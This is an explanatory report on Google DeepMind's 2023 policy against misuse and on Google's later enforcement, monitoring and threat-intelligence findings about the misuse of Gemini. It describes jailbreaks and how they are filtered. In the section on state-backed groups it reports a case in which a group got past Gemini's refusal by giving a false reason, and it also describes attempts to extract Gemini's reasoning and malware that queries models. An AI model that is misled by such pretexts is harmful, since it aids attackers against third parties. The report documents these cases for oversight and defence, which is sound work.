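# Google DeepMind's 2023 AI Safety Summit policy on preventing misuse of its models

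## What the UK government asked and what Google DeepMind answered

On 27 October 2023, a few days before an international summit on AI safety in England, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, Google DeepMind, published a long statement of its safety policies at the British government's request. Part of the statement dealt with misuse, which means the deliberate use of an AI model by a person or group to cause harm or break the law, such as having a chatbot draft a phishing email. The term doesn't cover harm caused by a chatbot's own mistakes, such as wrong medical advice. Google's public chatbot at the time was Bard, which the company later renamed Gemini.

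### The request

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement of 19 September, the government opened formal talks on 4 September with other countries and with "frontier" AI organisations, which build the most capable general-purpose models. One of the government's five objectives for the summit concerned what individual organisations should do to make these models safer.

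That same month the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote to the leading companies asking them to set out their safety policies. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published theirs together on 27 October, according to that day's press release, the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Inflection joined late, and the UK Government's page of policies lists it as the seventh company. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), also published on 27 October, collects the safety practices then in use or under discussion.

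All of this was voluntary. The government called its paper a point of reference and warned readers not to take it as "government policy that must be enacted". Misuse monitoring had even weaker backing than most of the nine areas in the request. Six of the nine repeated voluntary commitments that many leading companies had agreed with the White House in July 2023, while monitoring for misuse was one of two areas that the British government added because it thought those commitments did not go far enough. Publication formalised each company's position and opened it to public scrutiny, as ministers later told the UK Parliament.

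### Six practices against misuse

The government wrote its chapter on misuse for models that companies offer through an API (application programming interface). The model stays on the company's own computers, and customers send it requests and get answers back. The company can therefore see how people use the model, cut off a customer, tighten a filter or go back to an older version. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Google's Gemma, has far less control. Anyone can download the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces, and run the model where the developer can't see how they use it. The government accepted that open release of low-risk models lets more people examine and test them. It also pointed out that the developer then loses many of the methods on the government's list, though it can still try to enforce the licence.

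The government's list has six practices, starting with finding patterns of misuse. It said a company should look at other companies' models as well as its own, because if criminals have started phishing with a competitor's model, they may soon try the same elsewhere. The company should also publish what it learns in aggregate, and the government suggested figures such as the rate of harmful inputs that filters catch and the number of users the company has banned. Investigators of a severe case may need usage logs that are several months old, but keeping logs that long reduces other users' privacy, so the government asked companies to set a retention schedule and let them choose the length.

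The government next addressed filters on a model's inputs and outputs. An input filter blocks a request for advice on building a weapon before the model processes it, and an output filter blocks the instructions if the model writes them anyway. People try to bypass both with jailbreaks, prompts worded to evade a model's safeguards, so the government suggested that developers include known jailbreaks in the data they use to build the filters. It also warned that people could misuse the classifiers behind these filters, which are automated systems that label text as harmful or acceptable. For example, someone could use a classifier that scores aggression to train a more aggressive model.

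A third group of measures targets the model's answers. Developers can fine-tune a model, training it further on examples or on people's ratings of its answers, until it tends to refuse harmful requests. They can give it a standing instruction to ignore such requests. They can also use rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers, a scoring system rates each for harmfulness, and the user sees only the least harmful.

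The government's most detailed suggestions concern individual API users. If a filter blocks the same person several times in quick succession, they are probably trying to misuse the model or find a way round the filter. The company might then send a warning, investigate, slow the account down, apply stricter filters or ban the user. But safety researchers also trip filters, as do people asking about self-harm who have struggled to find help elsewhere. The government therefore wanted companies to explain their rules and hear appeals. Because a banned user can open another account, it also proposed "Know Your Customer" checks, with proof of identity where the risk is higher. It suggested that companies might reserve fine-tuning or looser filters for verified organisations. Companies would also need a protocol for deciding when to give the authorities information about a user.

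For the worst cases, the government wanted companies to be able to withdraw a model quickly or roll it back to an earlier version. Companies would need to establish in advance who can approve the step, what kind of misuse would justify it and how fast it must happen. The government also recommended occasional dry runs and advance notice to customers. The list ends with regular review of all these safeguards. A company should test how often and how quickly its monitoring catches misuse, for example through random audits of usage logs. It should also measure the effect on legitimate users by sampling blocked requests to see how many were harmless.

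### The joint answer on vulnerabilities and misuse

Google DeepMind (2023) answered the questions on vulnerability reporting and misuse in a single section because it considers the two closely connected. The company referred to seven areas where the government listed nine, but its headings cover all nine. Combining the two topics makes sense, since a new jailbreak is both a flaw in the model and a tool for misuse, and a company may well hear of it from an outsider. However, most of the section is about finding flaws, with rather little about finding the people who exploit them.

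Google DeepMind gave a prominent place to bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. It wrote that they could reveal new jailbreak prompts, or a model that helps a user assemble a bioweapon, and that Google had extended its own programme to AI. The terms of that programme, which Google (2023) had published the day before, on 26 October, were narrower. Google would not pay for jailbreaks that people carry out in their own sessions, and sent those reports to a separate channel for content problems. It also excluded harmful answers that anyone could already find online. It would pay for attacks on other people, such as hidden instructions that change someone else's account, and for the extraction of sensitive training data or of a confidential model.

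The exclusion left the bounty programme with little to offer against misuse itself, though there is a case for it, since getting a chatbot to give a bad answer is a different sort of discovery from breaking into someone's account. Google has kept the exclusion. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, announced a separate bounty for AI and said that payments for AI-related issues had totalled more than $430,000. They directed content-based safety concerns to the feedback tools inside Google's products, because those reports include the user context and model version that the safety teams need. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that jailbreaks remained outside the new programme.

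On monitoring after release, Google DeepMind described teams that watch social media, news sites, blogs, trade publications and newsletters for signs of emerging threats to Google's systems. These teams can find a jailbreak that is circulating on a forum, but a company has to look at prompts and accounts to find a user who keeps quiet about what they are doing. Google DeepMind also said it had been tracking how scientists use AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, and that more than a million people had consulted the AlphaFold database.

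Two further channels are shared across the industry. One is the AI Incidents Database, a public collection of more than 1,000 reported incidents. Its sponsors include the Partnership on AI, which Google helped found. The other is a "possible Responsible Disclosure Process" that members of the Frontier Model Forum had only begun to sketch, for telling one another about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind had launched the forum, an industry group, with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

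That plan led to an agreement about a year and a half later. All the member firms signed it, agreeing to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* of March 2025. The agreement is voluntary and was at first open only to members. By February 2026 the firms had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The *Progress Update* gives no figures on how much they shared or how often.

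In the rest of the joint section, Google DeepMind wrote that its generative models include safety features that block harmful content. It also summarised Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, which bans deception, illegal activity and attempts to get round the filters, among much else. On enforcement, the company wrote only that Bard, like Google's other services, "uses a combination of machine learning and human review", and did not say what the reviewers look at or what happens to users they catch. It then described the thumbs-down button for reporting bad answers, the notice warning that Bard may be inaccurate, and the "Google it" button for checking what Bard has written. These are sensible aids against error, but a person who wanted a harmful answer is unlikely to report it.

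### The answer beside the government's list

Other parts of the response also bear on misuse. Under capability scaling, Google DeepMind named "post-deployment monitoring protocols" among the measures that future frontier models might require. It was also considering whether to track deployments of riskier categories of model "in a way that enables rollbacks". It thought the models of the time were unlikely to need such methods. Under security, it mentioned a team that monitors all Google products and infrastructure around the clock, with a dedicated group for insider threats and abuse. In the part on identifying AI-generated material, it described Universal Translator, an experimental tool that dubs video and matches the speaker's lip movements. Only authorised partners could use the tool, and people reviewed its output. The table takes these passages into account.

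| Government practice | What Google DeepMind described as existing | What it described as under exploration | What it did not mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding patterns of misuse | Teams that watch public posts for threats; a Google-wide security monitoring team; support for the AI Incidents Database | Monitoring protocols for future frontier models; a disclosure process among companies | Rate of blocked inputs; number of banned users; retention periods for logs |
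| Input and output filters | Safety features that block harmful content | Nothing specific | Whether the features check inputs, outputs or both; how well they withstand jailbreaks |
| Other measures against harmful outputs | Training Bard on human feedback; regular updates to its safety methods | Broader mitigations for future frontier models | Standing instructions to refuse; rejection sampling |
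| Limits on individual API users | Terms of use; one tool for authorised partners only; access to a leading model for selected researchers | Nothing specific | Warnings, rate limits and bans; appeals; identity checks; rules for informing the authorities |
| Readiness for rapid withdrawal | Nothing specific | Tracking of riskier models so that rollback is possible | Who decides, on what grounds and how fast; dry runs |
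| Regular review of safeguards | Red-teaming (simulated attacks) and evaluations before and after release; a public hacking challenge in summer 2023; user feedback | New evaluations for dangerous capabilities | Audits of usage logs; share of harmless requests blocked; privacy cost of monitoring |

Google DeepMind's answer is least detailed on individual users. It wrote a good deal about what people may not do with its models and how outsiders can report a problem, but almost nothing about what it does to an account that breaks the rules. Its answer on rollback falls short because the company was considering it for models that did not yet exist, whereas the government wanted companies to be ready to withdraw a model already in use. Google may have had such measures in 2023, including regular account bans, but a reader could not tell from the response.

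### How outsiders judged it

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, published a quick comparison of the six original responses, *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues). Fifteen reviewers assessed the companies against the 42 practices in the government's paper. They gave each company 2 points for a practice it met, 1 for a practice it perhaps met and 0 for one it did not meet, and at least two people assigned and checked every score. Google DeepMind scored 75% (63 of a possible 84 points). Anthropic scored highest with 82%, followed by Microsoft, also with 75%, OpenAI with 74%, Amazon with 58% and Meta with 48%.

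Google DeepMind lost most of its points on capability scaling, where it had not yet published a policy. On misuse, the reviewers singled out Meta, which releases its models openly, as weak. No company met the practice on preparing for worst-case misuse through rapid rollback or withdrawal, which matches the empty cell in the table.

The total score is a poor guide to how well a company's policy covers misuse. If the six misuse practices each count once among the 42, they carry 12 of the 84 points, so a company could score zero on all six and still get 86%, more than any company got. The review also could not show what companies did in practice, because Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues scored how clearly the written policies matched the government's text. They did not test a filter or try to get an account banned, and a company that did more than it wrote down would have lost points.

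The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that favours an indefinite pause in progress toward smarter-than-human AI, gave a harsher verdict. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, Nate Soares placed Google DeepMind's statement "squarely in 'low-content corporate platitudes' territory" and said he would give every company an F, though he also said he had only skimmed the policies. His colleague Matthew Gray read them more closely and rated Google DeepMind's more favourably, ranking it far above Microsoft's. Gray noted that Google DeepMind had named assembling a bioweapon as something a model might help with, while Microsoft did not mention catastrophic risks of that kind. This persuaded Soares to move Google DeepMind slightly above Microsoft.

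Gray's own complaint was that Google DeepMind, in a passage on monitoring, had used AlphaFold's usage data to add up the benefits to science, when the question was whether anybody was generating proteins that could hurt people. The passage supports his complaint. The company introduced AlphaFold as an example of tracking a model's impact on society, and every figure it gave there measures a benefit. In another section, it said it had consulted outside experts on risks around the release of the AlphaFold database, so it had not ignored the danger. But that was a check before release, and the government had asked about what happens afterwards.

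Soares and Gray agreed that such documents can settle little. Gray said that unless a company disputes the question or gives a plainly foolish answer, "there isn't actually much to evaluate", and that a serious judgement would have to draw on the company's track record.

The companies may have written their answers without seeing the government's list. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* repeats answers from a letter of 5 October, three weeks before the list appeared. If Google DeepMind had not seen the list either, it would be unfair to fault it for omitting an appeals procedure. The company was also open about which measures it had in place and which it was still considering, and it conceded that Bard would continue to make mistakes. Any firm has good reason to be vague about how it detects abuse, because the people it hopes to catch can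 read the description too, and the government advised caution in sharing filters and the data behind them. This is a good reason to keep a classifier's workings secret, but a much weaker one for withholding the number of banned accounts. It does not apply to an appeals procedure, because users need to know about the procedure to use it.

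## Google's rules on prohibited use and how it enforces them

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2023), dated 14 March, was seven months old when Google DeepMind summarised it for the British government. It has three main headings: dangerous, illegal or malicious activity; content meant to misinform or mislead; and sexually explicit content. Most of the bans concern dangerous or illegal activity, including terrorist content, instructions for making illegal drugs, hate speech, scams, phishing, malware, tracking people without their consent and attempts to get round the safety filters.

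Google rewrote the policy on 17 December 2024, and that text was still current in August 2026. The *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has a fourth heading, for compromising the security of Google's or other people's services, which now covers phishing, malware and the circumvention of filters. Google also named non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual images made or shared without the subject's agreement) for the first time. Generating such images in 2023 would usually have broken the ban on sexually explicit content anyway.

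Google said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the revision "does not introduce any new policies" and does not change enforcement. That is fair for the passages on phishing and intimate imagery, but others changed in substance. In 2023 Google banned automated decisions in any domain that affects people's rights or well-being, such as employment or healthcare. It now bans them only where they do material harm to someone's rights and no human supervises them. Google also dropped a general ban on content that may have unfair or adverse impacts on people.

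The exceptions changed most. In 2023 they applied only to sexual content with a scientific, educational, documentary or artistic purpose. Google may now make exceptions to any of its rules on those grounds, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. Its announcement also mentions journalism, but the policy doesn't, so a reporter would have to rely on the documentary or public-benefit grounds. The wider exceptions could help a researcher who studies extremist propaganda, or a company that teaches its staff to recognise phishing. But Google decides when to apply them, and the policy has no procedure for requesting an exception in advance.

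Google changed its enforcement that same week through a different document. In an email quoted by the programmer Willison in *Preview*, Google told developers that it would log the prompts and responses of paying Gemini API customers from 13 December 2024, four days before the new policy appeared.

### From a refused prompt to a restricted account

Google bans people from using the Gemini app for phishing, for example by asking it for an email that appears to come from a bank and urges the reader to confirm a password through a link. Google lists this ban under its security heading, and phishing also falls under the ban on fraud and scams.

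Google relies first on the model's training. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), it uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others, to make its models follow its content policies, so Gemini should refuse harmful requests. But Google DeepMind researchers wrote in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that current techniques for teaching models to reject such requests "are not robust enough", and worked instead on systems that check requests as they come in. A phisher may not need a clever jailbreak. They can ask for a polite notice about a bank's new security procedure and add the link themselves, or claim that the email is for a staff training exercise, which many companies do run.

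Google therefore adds safety filters around the model and system instructions that steer its answers in certain situations. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, became generally available in mid-October 2026. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes three real-time checks against jailbreaks. Google analyses each request together with the surrounding conversation, components inside the system check for harmful requests that seem innocent, and continuous monitoring of the model's reasoning allows Google to stop a conversation that turns dangerous. Context could matter if, for example, a user who has just asked how to collect passwords then requests a polite bank notice, which would be harmless by itself.

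The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes this layering as "defence-in-depth". It concludes that safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring protect better together, because each limits the damage when another fails.

Google says on the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that automated systems and human reviewers look for signs of misuse, including fraud and attempts to evade its protections. After Google confirms a violation, it notifies the user in the app or by email. If the user repeatedly violates the policy, Google may restrict their use of its generative AI or their whole Google account. The restriction notice includes a link to appeal.

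Google DeepMind left the notices, restrictions and appeals out of its 2023 response, and Google still doesn't say how many violations lead to a restriction or how quickly it decides appeals. A wrong decision can harm a user because the restriction may apply to their email and stored files as well as the chatbot.

### What Google logs for developers and businesses

A phisher who wants thousands of personalised emails would probably use the API. Google says in *Abuse monitoring* that it keeps prompts, any added context and the model's responses for 55 days. Automated systems scan this traffic, and if a project repeatedly looks suspicious, Google may pass it to authorised employees, who can confirm or correct the automated judgement. High volume makes their job easier, because one fake bank notice might be a training exercise, but several thousand addressed to customers of the same bank are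 much harder to explain. However, Google's examples of what the scans look for are hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, and phishing fits only loosely under the last.

Google may begin by emailing the developer to ask about the project. It can also temporarily limit or suspend access, and for serious violations it may permanently close access to the API and other Google services. The Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, has reported account closures of this kind. Developers can appeal a suspension or closure, but the API rules offer no way to opt out of monitoring. Developers can switch off the separate usage logs described in Google's *Data logging and sharing*, but this does not turn off the abuse logs.

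Businesses that use Gemini through Google Cloud get different terms. For most Gemini models, Google may log prompts only after a classifier has detected suspicious activity. As of November 2026, Google's terms let it keep those prompts for up to 90 days, up from 30 days in September 2025. Authorised employees may read the flagged prompts and contact the customer. Google may suspend or end the customer's access if the customer doesn't deal with the problem, or if the abuse is severe or keeps recurring.

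Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a separate contract that mostly larger organisations sign, are exempt from this logging by default. In August 2026, other customers could apply for an exemption through a Google form. The November terms no longer include the form, so these customers appear to have lost that option.

Google has stricter terms for some powerful models. It may log and automatically analyse all prompts and responses for Cyber Permissive, a version of Gemini 4 Argon, keeping them in the customer's own cloud environment for up to 30 days. Employees may also review flagged prompts from customers on the standard terms, but not from those with a master agreement. Google monitors the most capable Anthropic and OpenAI models on its cloud more closely than most of its own, logging every prompt and response for up to 30 days, although some model providers let approved projects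 avoid this.

### Gemma beyond Google's sight

This monitoring doesn't cover a phisher who downloads Gemma and runs it on their own computer. For earlier versions of Gemma, Google relies on a contract, the *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026), which requires users to obey the law and the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024). That policy bans illegal and malicious activity. Anyone who passes the model on must bind the next user to the same restrictions. Google reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", and if it terminates the agreement after a breach, the user must delete every copy.

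To use these powers, Google would have to learn of the breach and identify who was responsible, so they pose little risk to an anonymous phisher. The terms matter more to a company that openly sells a service built on Gemma and could lose its right to use the model.

Even this contract doesn't cover the newest version. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced the model's release under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no list of prohibited uses. Google said it chose this licence because developers already understand its terms for modifying and reusing the model. The licence doesn't forbid using a downloaded copy of Gemma 4 for phishing, though phishing is still illegal.

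The ban applies again if the same person uses Gemma 4 through Google's servers. According to a reply to Dawid_M in the Google developer forum thread *GEMMA API. Important question*, the API terms and the Prohibited Use Policy apply in that case.

| | Gemini app | Paid Gemini API | Google Cloud, most Gemini models | Downloaded Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against phishing | Prohibited Use Policy | Prohibited Use Policy and API terms | Prohibited Use Policy and cloud terms | Licence terms for earlier versions; none in the Gemma 4 licence |
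| Logs for abuse monitoring | No period given in the enforcement rules | Prompts, context and responses for 55 days | Flagged prompts for up to 90 days | None |
| Human review | Yes | Authorised employees | Authorised employees, except under a master agreement | None |
| Strongest penalty | Restriction of the Google account | Permanent closure, including other Google services | Termination of cloud access | Termination of the licence for earlier versions |

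### Extra rules for severe misuse

Google has a separate policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, for misuse that could do harm on a much larger scale. Google DeepMind published the first version in May 2024, seven months after the Cambridge reviewers marked the company down for having no policy on capability scaling. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) appeared on 17 April and was still the latest in July.

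The Framework is built on what Google calls Critical Capability Levels. These are the points at which a model could contribute to severe harm if Google took no precautions. Three of them concern misuse:

- A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".
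- It reaches the cyber level if it gives that much help with high-impact cyberattacks.
- It reaches the manipulation level, which Google calls exploratory, if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with harm on the same scale.

Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI. Version 3.1 also introduced a lower "tracked" level for CBRN attacks whose harm would be significant but not severe. A model would be unlikely to reach the cyber level just by writing better phishing emails.

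Google fully assesses a model only at certain points in its development, so it also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to warn it that a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber misuse but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's disclosure. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response. This usually means stronger safeguards, but Google may instead move the threshold if it finds that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable.

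At a critical level the requirements are heavier. Google must develop safeguards against the dangerous capability, test them and estimate the remaining risk. It must also write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that this risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must approve all this before Google releases the model outside the company. Google may skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. After release, it may revise the safety case in response to incidents. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes tests of how well that model's safeguards cover cyber and CBRN misuse and how well they resist jailbreaks.

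The Framework suggests safeguards such as monitoring, account moderation and user verification but requires none of them. It requires Google to follow a process, and the outcome depends on Google's own judgement of acceptable risk, which may take competitors into account. If another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google can reason that its own release adds little danger. This may be true of any single release, but if every company reasons the same way, the least careful one sets the standard for all. Google recognises part of this problem, warning that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

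Google recommends protecting a model's weights against insiders and well-resourced criminals at all three misuse levels. It can still decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

### Privacy and legitimate users

The strongest reason to keep logs is to catch people who spread a harmful task over many harmless-looking requests. A reviewer may recognise a phishing campaign only by reading weeks of prompts together. Google's limits of 30 to 90 days will sometimes fall short of the several months that the British government thought severe cases might require. On Google Cloud, if the classifier misses the start of a campaign on an ordinary Gemini model, Google will not have logged those prompts.

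Most people whose prompts are in the API logs have done nothing wrong, and their prompts may contain source code, medical details or a client's secrets. Google says that only authorised employees can review the logs and that it doesn't train models on them. Cloud customers can normally encrypt data with keys they control, but Google doesn't use those keys for its abuse logs.

Logging only flagged prompts, as Google does for most Gemini models on its cloud, is a reasonable compromise for ordinary risks. The exemption for master-agreement customers is harder to defend because it depends on the type of contract, not on what the model can do. Google knows who these customers are, and many have strict duties of confidentiality, but the exemption would also cover a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen login.

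Closer monitoring also catches more people with good reasons for their requests. A security team that writes fake phishing emails to train its colleagues sends much the same prompts as a criminal, and a filter can't distinguish them from the text alone. Google has begun to deal with this in cybersecurity by vetting users. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Google first released the model to a select group of trusted defenders through its Fairwind Program. This resembles the British government's suggestion that companies reserve looser filters for verified organisations.

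Similarly, users of the Cyber Permissive version face fewer refusals, but under its logging terms Google may keep a fuller record of what they do. For a professional security team, that is probably better than a strict filter. An independent researcher who can't get through the vetting still faces the ordinary filters, and the appeal process on Google's help page is for restricted accounts, not refused answers.

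## Google's own reports on the misuse of Gemini

Google's main public account of how it deals with misuse comes from the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks hackers and propaganda groups, some of which work for governments. Between January 2025 and November 2026, GTIG published six reports on how these groups use AI, covering Gemini, other companies' models, and open-weight models that the groups run themselves.

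### How GTIG learns of misuse

According to the May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, GTIG's three sources are activity on Gemini, break-ins investigated by Mandiant (Google's incident response unit), and its own research.

Google can compare a group's Gemini prompts with what the group does next, which no outside researcher can do. The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a case from late 2025 in which a group that GTIG had not linked to any country used Gemini to look for account credentials and email addresses. Shortly afterwards, GTIG saw the group target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector.

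Mandiant's investigators start with the victim's computers, where they can find an attacker's tools regardless of which company's AI model was used, though the traces may not identify the model. GTIG's own research draws on malware samples, criminal forums and, in the most important case of 2026, a server that an attacker had left exposed.

Each source has gaps. Google's logs don't cover groups that use another company's model, and Mandiant investigates only after someone has noticed a break-in. GTIG can more easily recognise groups it already tracks, so new ones are probably under-represented. GTIG also focuses on hacking and propaganda, so much of what Google prohibits, such as non-consensual intimate imagery, falls largely outside its work.

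### From faster work to malware that calls a model

The first report, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, came out in January 2025. Google later said that hackers at the time were using Gemini "mostly for productivity gains". They did familiar work faster but gained no new abilities. Google said it was disabling the accounts and projects of the groups involved.

In November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported a new development, malware with AI features. It lists five families, three of which attackers had already used in real operations. Some contacted a language model while running and could obtain new instructions from it. Ordinary malware carries fixed instructions, which antivirus software can be trained to recognise.

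PROMPTFLUX, malware that GTIG found in June 2025, used the Gemini API to rewrite its own code. One version did this every hour. PROMPTFLUX was unfinished, and GTIG judged that it couldn't yet break into a victim's device or network. Google disabled the accounts behind it. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used another program, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. GTIG called this the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. PROMPTSTEAL got its commands for collecting documents from Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, through the hosting platform Hugging Face, so Google had no accounts to close.

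State-backed groups also used Gemini directly. A North Korean group that steals cryptocurrency used it to research where wallet software stores its data and to write messages to lure victims. A suspected Chinese group that had gained access to a victim's cloud systems asked Gemini for help navigating the unfamiliar systems.

Another China-linked group asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the group had already broken into. When Gemini refused, the group gave a false reason for asking, received useful help, and kept using the same pretext for other work. Google pointed out that the questions would have been harmless from an honest user. It disabled the group's accounts and said it had since strengthened its classifiers and the model. Google's series is more believable because it reports a failure of the company's own safeguards.

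An Iranian group called TEMP.Zagros asked Gemini for help with a script for controlling hacked computers and carelessly left the address of its control server and an encryption key in the script. Google used this information to disrupt the group's wider campaign.

### Attempts to copy Gemini

The February 2026 report covers the last three months of 2025. Google found a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts, the largest count in the series, to try to extract Gemini's reasoning. In model extraction, also called distillation, someone sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers, which costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Google normally shows users only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, and this campaign sought the full version. Google inferred from the range of questions that the aim was to reproduce that reasoning in languages other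 than English.

Google said its systems detected the campaign "in real time" and protected the reasoning. It did not say how many of the prompts Gemini had answered by then. It attributed extraction attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world. It said it had seen no direct attacks on its models by the state-backed groups it tracks.

Extraction breaks Google's terms, and Google regards it as theft of intellectual property. The main victim is Google, which wrote that such attacks don't usually put ordinary users at risk. It is odd that the report's best figure is for extraction. The report gives no comparable count for its phishing and hacking cases, where the victims were other people.

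Those cases mostly continued the kinds of misuse seen in 2025. APT42, an Iranian state-backed group, gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona that the target might respond to. A North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters used Gemini to look up defence companies, job roles and salaries. One Chinese group, UNC795, used Gemini several days a week for research and help with code, but Gemini refused to help it build tools that broke Google's policy. Propagandists from China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia used AI to produce satire and other political material. Such groups made articles and other content with Gemini, but Google had not found this content in circulation. Google concluded that neither hackers nor propagandists had gained a breakthrough capability, and said it had disabled the accounts and updated its protections.

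The February report also described HONESTCUE, malware that requests code from the Gemini API and uses that code to download and run a second program. GTIG thought that one person or a small group was still testing it. Google conceded that the prompt inside HONESTCUE is not malicious by itself and that nobody would be likely to flag it out of context. GTIG identified the misuse from samples of the malware.

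### The first zero-day exploit linked to AI

In May 2026 GTIG reported that criminals had prepared an exploit for a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about. GTIG believed they had used AI to develop the exploit, the first such case it had seen. The exploit let someone with a valid password skip the second login check on a popular web-based administration tool, which GTIG did not name. Several criminal groups planned to use the exploit on a large scale. GTIG told the tool's maker about the flaw and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

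Google did not believe that the criminals had used Gemini. It could have checked its own logs, but didn't say whether it had. It had "high confidence" that they had used some AI model because the code had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then had a chatbot write the code. As evidence that a model found the flaw, Google said it was a mistake in the program's logic, which conventional scanning tools tend to miss and language models are increasingly able to spot.

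PROMPTSPY, an Android spying program first identified by the security company ESET, sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and gets back instructions on where to tap or swipe. Google disabled the accounts involved and found no app containing PROMPTSPY in its Play store. The Chinese group APT27 used Gemini to speed up work on software for managing a network of relay devices, probably to hide where its attacks came from. APT45, which Google links to North Korea, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them, but Google did not say which model received them.

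### Attacks with less human direction

The September edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which covers the second quarter of the year, describes how attackers moved from single prompts to AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. Riley (2026) reported in *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* that Mandiant investigated an intruder who got into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of agents there. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours and fixed their own technical problems. The intruder had built the system around an AI coding chatbot, which Riley doesn't name.

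In the Gemini case in that report, a China-linked espionage group used Gemini to design a system that would automate the early stages of a break-in. The group only got as far as trying to build the system, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved. SecurityBrief US reported that a second China-linked group asked several models for exploit scripts, phishing messages and help with errors while it built a similar system.

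GTIG said in September that it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, reported one as its main case, which Otto (2026) described in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. The attackers' system, exploit_agent, monitored security updates to widely used software. It compared the old code with the new to find what had been fixed, then wrote an exploit and ran it, all without a person's approval. The targets were apparently French media, entertainment and education websites. Unlike the criminals in the May case, these attackers targeted flaws that already had a fix, and relied on website owners being slow to install it.

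According to Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, GTIG's evidence came from the exposed server, which held the attack system and data stolen from victims. A comment in one of the files described exploit_agent as a "pilot". The stolen data shows that the operator had broken into real organisations, but the press accounts don't make clear how many of those break-ins the system carried out alone. However, GTIG's Kelli Vanderlee said in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that this was the first case GTIG had identified in which attackers automated the whole sequence, including using the exploit to gain unauthorised access.

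The system combined several models, some local and others run by outside AI companies. Otto names none of them and mentions no closed accounts. At least some of the requests must have gone through companies that could have monitored them, but GTIG's evidence came from the attacker's server.

The November report also covers an August campaign against customers of PaperCut, an Australian maker of print management software. Attackers used language models to test known flaws and draw up target lists, then attacked hundreds of organisations. Otto also reported that GTIG counted 22 zero-days exploited in August, against a monthly average of eight in 2025. GTIG counted zero-days whether or not the attackers used AI, so the figure can't show how much of the rise AI caused. AI also produces a lot of useless attack code. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October, hundreds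 of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most didn't work.

| Report and period | Use of Gemini | Use of other or unnamed models | Google's action on Gemini misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025: up to publication | Mostly to do familiar work faster | Not part of Google's later summary | Disabled accounts and projects |
| November 2025: mainly 2025 | Research, phishing and coding by Chinese, Iranian and North Korean groups; experimental PROMPTFLUX malware | Qwen in PROMPTSTEAL, which a Russian group used against Ukraine | Disabled accounts; strengthened classifiers and model |
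| February 2026: October to December 2025 | Extraction campaign of over 100,000 prompts; target research and coding by state-backed groups; HONESTCUE malware | Other AI tools alongside Gemini in some target research | Protected Gemini's reasoning; disabled accounts; strengthened classifiers and model |
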